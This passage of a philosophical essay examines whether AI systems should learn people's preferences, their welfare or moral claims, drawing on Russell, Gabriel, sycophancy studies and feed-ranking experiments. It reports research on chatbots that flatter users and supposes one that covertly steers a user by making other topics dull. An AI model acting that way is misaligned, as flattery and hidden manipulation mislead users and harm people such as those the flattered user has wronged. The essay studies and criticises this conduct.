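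- Ana's utility is *a* + *k*(Ana)·*b*
- Ben's utility is *b* + *k*(Ben)·*a*
- The sum is (1 + *k*(Ben))·*a* + (1 + *k*(Ana))·*b*

If Ana is selfish and her *k* is zero, while Ben is kind and his is 0.5, the sum is 1.5*a* + *b*. A machine that maximises this sum gives Ana's well-being 1.5 times the weight of Ben's, because he cares about her and she doesn't care about him. Dworkin would call this double counting, and Arrow worried that it penalises altruists.

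Russell agrees that the result may look grossly unfair, but says that in this model Ben would be at peace with it and would even resist having resources transferred back to him. To make this more believable, he suggests that we think of Ana as Ben's newborn daughter. That does make it believable, but perhaps only because parents should put their babies first. If Ana were instead Ben's idle and demanding sister-in-law, Ben might be just as much at peace, but we might still think that he deserved an equal share.

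Malice makes *k* negative. If Ana's *k* is −2, Ben's well-being has a weight of −1 in the sum, so the machine would harm Ben even if this did nothing for Ana's intrinsic well-being. Russell follows Harsanyi in recommending that machines ignore such preferences, and describes this as putting "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". In slides from a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he proposes to "zero out" preferences that arise from sadism, pride or envy.

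The book is more hesitant about pride and envy, partly because we can't easily separate envy from a lack of concern. Suppose that Ana cares about Ben with a *k* of 0.5, but that her utility also falls by 0.25 for every unit by which he is better off than she is. Her utility is then:

*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.25(*b* − *a*) = 1.25*a* + 0.25*b*

This ranks every outcome in the same order as *a* + 0.2*b*, the utility of someone who doesn't envy Ben but cares about him only a little. If we ignore envy, Ben's well-being gets a weight of 1.5 when Ana is the caring but envious person and 1.2 when she is the less caring one, though her preferences between outcomes would be the same either way. So even after the designers have decided that envy shouldn't count, they may not be able to tell from those preferences how much of it to remove.

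Russell argues that machines can learn from wicked people without becoming wicked, just as criminologists study crime without becoming criminals. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, a machine that observes him needn't learn to take bribes. It can learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for ways to help that don't hurt anyone else. This is a good argument, but it depends on learning what someone wants being different from adopting his aims. For the same reason, a machine that has learned what the official wants doesn't yet have the aim of helping him, and its designers have to give it that aim.

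### What the system inherits

A system that learns only r inherits both the difference between r and w and the difference between w and c. Better information can reduce the first difference more than the second.

Suppose Ana wants her monument to last for centuries and doesn't know that the local stone crumbles in frost. If someone tells her, she may come to prefer the holiday, and her new preference is probably a better guide to what is good for her. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) discusses AI systems that would do what people would want if they were rational and informed. On theories of welfare that count only informed desires, learning these preferences comes close to learning w. The system could also ask people which option would be better *for them*, instead of which they prefer. Ruth prefers saving the forest to advancing her career, but she can tell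 us that advancing her career would be better for her.

This narrows the difference between r and w but doesn't always remove it. Gabriel points out that a fully informed person can still want to harm herself. He also quotes Sen's remark that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to their deprivation. If such a person says she is content with very little, telling her more facts may not change her mind. Hedonists and list theorists will say that even her best-informed preferences are only evidence of what is good for her. But they can be good evidence, particularly about what she enjoys.

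The difference between w and c, however, can remain even when Ana is right about what is good for her. Suppose she knows everything about stone, and the monument really would be as good for her as she thinks. We can then learn both r and w from her answers. The egoist still thinks that the foundation has no reason to help her unless this would benefit the foundation, and Scanlon can still think that Ben's need for food is more urgent. Neither is making a mistake about Ana that more of her choices could correct.

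Asking a different question, as we did with Ruth, would not be enough to learn about c. If the foundation asked the public who should get the grant, 70% might say Ben. This would be worth knowing, but it would only show what people think about Ana's and Ben's claims, and they could be wrong, especially if most of them dislike Ana's religion. Gabriel argues that AI can't be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because we can't work out what we ought to do simply by studying what people do or believe. Perhaps the foundation should follow public opinion anyway, because this is a fair way to settle disagreements, but that is a moral view about how to use the survey. If the foundation ran a second survey asking whether to follow the first, it would still have to decide whether to follow the second.

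The designers have to supply an equivalent of the promotion premise, which they do by choosing the system's objective. A salesman could use the foundation's scores to build a system that works out how much Ana would pay for a block of stone and charges her accordingly. Someone who hated Ana and Ben could put a minus sign in front of the sum and build a system that gave each of them whatever they least wanted. Both systems would have the same information about Ana and Ben as the foundation's system and would differ from it only in their objectives.

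The designers needn't believe the promotion premise to do this. A company may train its chatbot to please people only because pleased customers pay. The chatbot will then behave in some ways as if everyone had a reason to give people what they prefer. Building a machine to promote people's preferences also doesn't show that the premise is true. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) mentions preferences, idealised preferences, well-being and ethical rankings as different ways of ordering outcomes. It recognises that developers may have to choose among these without spelling out their choices, and that training a system may implicitly favour some answers about which of them matters.

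A preference utilitarian may object that this is simpler than I suggest. If Hare is right, people's claims on each other depend only on how strongly they prefer things, once we allow for ignorance and confusion. A system that had measured everyone's informed preferences on a common scale would then have all the information it needed about Ana and Ben. Russell has some sympathy with this view. He thinks neither philosophers nor AI researchers need to stipulate what is good for people, since people can do that for themselves.

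I agree that if preference utilitarianism is true, nothing is missing in principle from data about people's preferences. But the data can't show that the theory is true, because Ana would have picked the monument 88% of the time either way. If the foundation's designers decide that claims depend only on preferences, they may be right, but they will need an argument like Hare's, with its premises about moral judgement and imagination.

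Few people accept the view in such a pure form. Harsanyi and Russell come close, but neither thinks a machine should help Dennis ruin the baker, however strongly he prefers it. They didn't reach that conclusion from Dennis's preferences.

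## Alternatives to stated preferences in AI design

People may prefer things that do them no good, so even a designer who is sure that we should promote people's welfare has a reason not to build a system that learns only what people prefer. Recent experiments with chatbots and social media feeds give some idea of how often this happens.

### Flattering assistants

Suppose Ann shouts at her sister for missing Ann's first recital, then asks a chatbot whether she was right to. She may prefer a chatbot that says yes to one that asks why her sister didn't come. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them "sycophancy".

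In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

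This doesn't show that flattery made anyone's life worse. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they thought and intended to do, but not how their lives went afterwards. They also heard only one side of each quarrel, and if Ann was in the right, feeling surer of it may do her no harm. The results may matter more to people like her sister, who might now have to wait longer for an apology.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to measuring welfare. In one experiment, 500 Americans talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than other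 participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

In another experiment, the same team randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of these chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. But they spent as much time with others, and the team found no difference in how good or bad they felt.

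Whether these results show harm depends on what welfare is. A hedonist would see no sign of harm. A life-satisfaction theorist would want to know how satisfied people were with their lives as a whole, and a list theorist would want to know whether their friendships had actually got worse. The difference in satisfaction was also small and wasn't one of the main outcomes the researchers set out to test. And the people who chose the flatterer in the first experiment weren't the people who used it for three weeks in the second, so we can't tell whether flattery is bad for those who want it most.

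Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured well-being more directly. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to a chatbot for twenty minutes. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it. But their well-being was no better than the control group's, and just after the conversation it had been slightly worse.

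So people can willingly act on a chatbot's advice without lasting benefit. But the control group also talked to a chatbot, about hobbies, so the advice might have helped if that chat helped just as much. Both this team and Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and newer assistants might do better or worse.

### Feeds that people say they want

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicting what each user will click on, reply to or linger over. This treats people's behaviour as the best evidence of what they want, but we could ask them instead.

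Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the person wanted to see others like it. Overall, people very slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by a small difference of 0.18 standard deviations.

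The team then put together a hypothetical feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry than the algorithm's, and people reported feeling happier when they read them. That is some evidence about welfare if hedonism is true, but nobody used the new feed, so we don't know how it would affect people over a month or a year.

The new feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own political side, but about as much towards the other side. If people on the other side have a claim not to be abused, we can't expect to meet it by asking readers what they want to read.

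Later researchers have built feeds from what users say they want and let the users try them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted to see in 48% of cases, and a baseline feed in 29%. This is a good reason to think the interviews worked. But the comparison measures a second preference, and someone who asks for a feed full of gossip and enjoys it more than her old one might still be better off without either.

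In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five algorithms that favoured posts they hoped would be good for society, such as posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The algorithms changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. People came to feel slightly less hostile to the other party, with the gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties falling by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on their well-being. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team suggest that news about the other side may be "kind of a downer".

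If the reduction in hostility is valuable, it is probably valuable mainly for the sake of other people. We could defend these feeds even though they didn't make their users better off and weren't what the users would have chosen, but we would need a view about what users or platforms owe to other citizens.

### Gabriel's six targets

In his 2020 article on AI and values, Gabriel listed six aims that designers could give a system, and most later proposals start from a similar list. Suppose Ann, still angry, asks her chatbot to write a letter telling her sister not to come for Christmas.

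- If it follows her instructions, it writes exactly that letter.
- If it follows her intentions, it may work out that she is hoping for an apology, and write a letter that is likely to get one.
- If it follows her revealed preferences, it takes her side, because she keeps coming back to replies that do.
- If it follows her informed preferences, it writes what she would want to send if she knew that her sister had been in hospital on the night of the recital.
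- If it serves her interests, it helps her to do whatever would be best for her.
- If it follows values, it does what it morally ought to do, as Ann or her society understands this.

Instructions, intentions and both kinds of preference all depend on what Ann wants. They may be good evidence of what is good for her, but only her interests are the same as her welfare. To serve her interests, the designers need some view of what welfare is.

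A chatbot that serves only Ann's interests may do nothing for her sister. Suppose Ann owes her sister money and would be better off if they never spoke again. The chatbot might then write the unkindest letter it could. Of the options listed, only the appeal to values can give the sister's interests weight independent of Ann's. Whether it does depends on which values the designers choose. If the designers are egoists, or let Ann choose the values while she is angry, the chatbot may still give her sister's interests no weight.

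Gabriel favours values, but he recognises that people disagree about morality and that designers shouldn't simply impose their own view. He therefore suggests looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. One way to find them is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. With such principles, designers might be able to decide what the chatbot should do without settling what is good for Ann. People who disagree about whether she would be happier without her sister could still agree that the chatbot shouldn't lie about either of them.

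### Norms for an assistant's role

Tan and colleagues criticise the use of preferences as a target. They think an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They want everyone with a stake in how the role is performed to negotiate and agree on these standards.

We judge librarians by standards of this kind. A good librarian finds the book you ask for, mentions a better one if she knows of one, and doesn't tell your neighbours what you borrow. But she won't let you tear out the pages you need, since other readers may need them too. She can do all this without a theory of what makes your life go well.

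Role norms are better guides to how an assistant should treat people than to what is good for them. They can also explain why Ann's assistant should help her rather than her sister, even though neither woman matters more. A lifeguard has a reason to watch the swimmers at her pool that a sunbather there doesn't have. This reason is agent-relative, because it refers to the pool that *she* is responsible for. Similarly, Ann's assistant can work for Ann because that is its job.

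People could also agree on these norms without agreeing about why other people matter. An egoist might support a rule against assistants that write abusive letters because he doesn't want to receive one. The rule would then protect Ann's sister even though the egoist rejects the promotion premise. But her protection would be rather insecure, because he would have no reason to keep supporting the rule if he became powerful enough to be sure that nobody would send him such a letter. So it matters whether the agreement has to be fair, and a requirement of fairness already treats other people's interests as important.

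Some of those affected by an AI assistant can't negotiate. An assistant may help a father decide how to look after his baby, or a farmer decide how to house her pigs. Someone has to represent the baby and the pigs, and doing this well requires knowing what is good for them. Welfare also matters when an assistant's role involves caring for people. We can agree that an assistant that gives medical advice should act in the patient's interest and still disagree about whether another painful year of life would be good for her.

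### Richer models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, hope to improve the information a system has about people. They object that a preference could come from almost anything, including addiction, fashion or family pressure. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, a ranking of her preferences looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. The ranking also cannot show that she cares about honesty *because* it makes trust possible.

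Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by excluding choices people make when addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that we can't decide which choices to exclude by looking at preferences alone. To say that an addict's choices don't count, we need a view about what makes a choice someone's own or what makes a life go well.

One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind people's choices and how their values support each other. Its proponents compare such a model to a grammar because it would restrict what counts as a value without determining which values people hold, much as grammatical rules restrict what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. In one example, an assistant learns that a user asking about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life, and can advise her accordingly.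 The proponents admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

This would be an improvement if it worked. An assistant that had information about why Ann was angry could infer that she values her sister's company and that the letter would put it at risk. On theories of welfare that give weight to a person's considered values, that information would also be much better evidence of what is good for her than a record of which replies she liked.

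It is less clear that a model can do this neutrally. Edelman and colleagues say that their project doesn't impose any single vision of human flourishing, but they want to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and community, from tastes, fads and addictions. A hedonist might think that a person's taste for silly quiz programmes contributes as much to her welfare as her love of her community. This distinction may allow for many different kinds of life, but it isn't neutral between theories of welfare.

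The proposal represents people's concern for each other better than a ranking of preferences does, because it includes shared norms and commitments. If Ann has promised to look after her sister, a thick model could record both the promise and why she thinks it binds her. But the model records only what Ann herself accepts, so if she thought that promises to sisters didn't count, we would need more than an accurate model of her values to say that she was wrong. Similarly, we couldn't tell from a perfect model of Idris's values whether Ben should give him the stone for his monument.

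Smart and colleagues also want researchers to look beyond preferences, but they recommend anthropology more than philosophy. Of the papers they reviewed, 91% didn't identify the people whose values they discussed, and only 3% described values "thickly", in the context of a particular way of life. The 3% figure is less reliable because the reviewers agreed only about 53% of the time on whether a description was thick or thin.

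The review sketches alternatives without developing any of them into a target for an AI system. One comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who thought of value as how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms their society recognises. This would help a designer understand people whose lives are very unlike her own. Suppose Ann, a cellist, lives in a village where everyone, including Ann, admires widows who give up music for life. If her husband died, an anthropologist could explain what giving up the cello would mean to her. But we could still ask whether it would be good for her, and whether her friends should help her do it or try to talk her out of it.

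### What developers tell their models

AI companies already publish written rules for their models that combine several of the targets above. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants now. It regards flattery and encouraging isolation as bad for people, but it also regards paternalism and moralising as disrespectful and wants Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives. OpenAI says in its Model Spec that an assistant is there to help users, not flatter them. In October 2025, it added a section meant to stop its models from encouraging isolation or emotional dependence on the models.

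Both companies want their models to consider what is good for users as well as what users ask for. Neither defines welfare, and perhaps neither should, but their models then have to work out what "flourishing" involves. Anthropic partly uses what people would endorse on reflection, for example to distinguish harmless from harmful reliance on Claude, which is close to Gabriel's informed preferences. This helps to judge whether reliance is harmful for someone who would be horrified to learn how much time she spends talking to a chatbot, but not for someone who knows this and is content.

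Both companies' guidance on third parties mostly limits what a model may do to them on a user's behalf. OpenAI restricts help with harming others. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caring about the well-being of people who aren't giving it instructions. If Claude is negotiating for Ann, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but it shouldn't represent their interests. This is closer to the norms of a decent solicitor than to the promotion premise, since a solicitor who refuses to lie to Ben for Ann's sake isn't thereby trying to make Ben's life go better.

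Edelman and colleagues doubt that written rules are enough, because instructions in ordinary language leave too much to a model's interpretation and don't commit anyone to an account of what values are. This is a fair worry about a word like "flourishing", but anyone can read the rules and object to them, which is much harder to do with a score inside a neural network.

### Who decides what is good for users?

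If a developer decides that flattery is bad for people and removes it, many users lose the assistant they would have chosen. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles would solve the problem, because so many people would choose the flattering one. They expect prevention to depend mainly on how developers build their models. A critic may reply that such a developer resembles the warden who locked his residents in to hear about astronomy, but decides for hundreds of millions of people.

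The comparison seems unfair if the developer only declines to flatter people. If Ann's friend won't tell her she was right to shout, he isn't forcing anything on her, and she can ask someone else. It would be different if the chatbot secretly tried to reconcile her with her sister by making every other topic of conversation dull, because Ann couldn't object to something she didn't know was happening. So developers may have more freedom to withhold things they think are bad for users than to steer users towards things they think are good for them, especially if they are open about what they are doing.

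Disagreement about welfare is harder to avoid. A developer acting on the three-week experiment would have to decide whether to go by people's moods or by their satisfaction with their social lives. The developer could use each user's own standards, as Haybron and Tiberius recommend for governments, but many users will never have considered which matters more.

These difficulties make preferences look attractive again, because developers can at least be held accountable for satisfying them. If a company says that it gives Ann what she prefers, she can dispute this and may be able to prove her case from the company's own records. She will find it much harder to disprove a claim that the company serves her flourishing. A company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer might also sincerely come to believe that long conversations are good for them.

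Edelman and colleagues would answer that companies already exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences. They also point out that preferences are less neutral than they look. We could ask Ann to make infinitely many comparisons, and we can't choose between them without some idea of what is worth asking about. To find out whether she values honesty, for example, we have to know to ask her about cases in which the truth would hurt.

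I think both sides are right, and that developers should keep preferences as evidence even if they aim at something else. They could ask Ann now what she thinks of the chatbot's reply, and ask her in a month whether she is glad of it. If her answers differ, the second may be the better guide to her welfare, unless she has just got used to not speaking to her sister. A developer who overrides what users say they want should be able to explain what evidence would change their mind.

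But this makes developers accountable mainly to their users. Ann can rate the letter, complain about it or switch to another chatbot, but her sister, who only receives it, can't, and may not even know that a chatbot wrote it. Ann's preferences reflect her sister's interests only as far as Ann cares about her, and she may not care much this Christmas. If developers think that her sister matters in her own right, they will have to ask people in her position what they think of such letters, or write a rule on their behalf.
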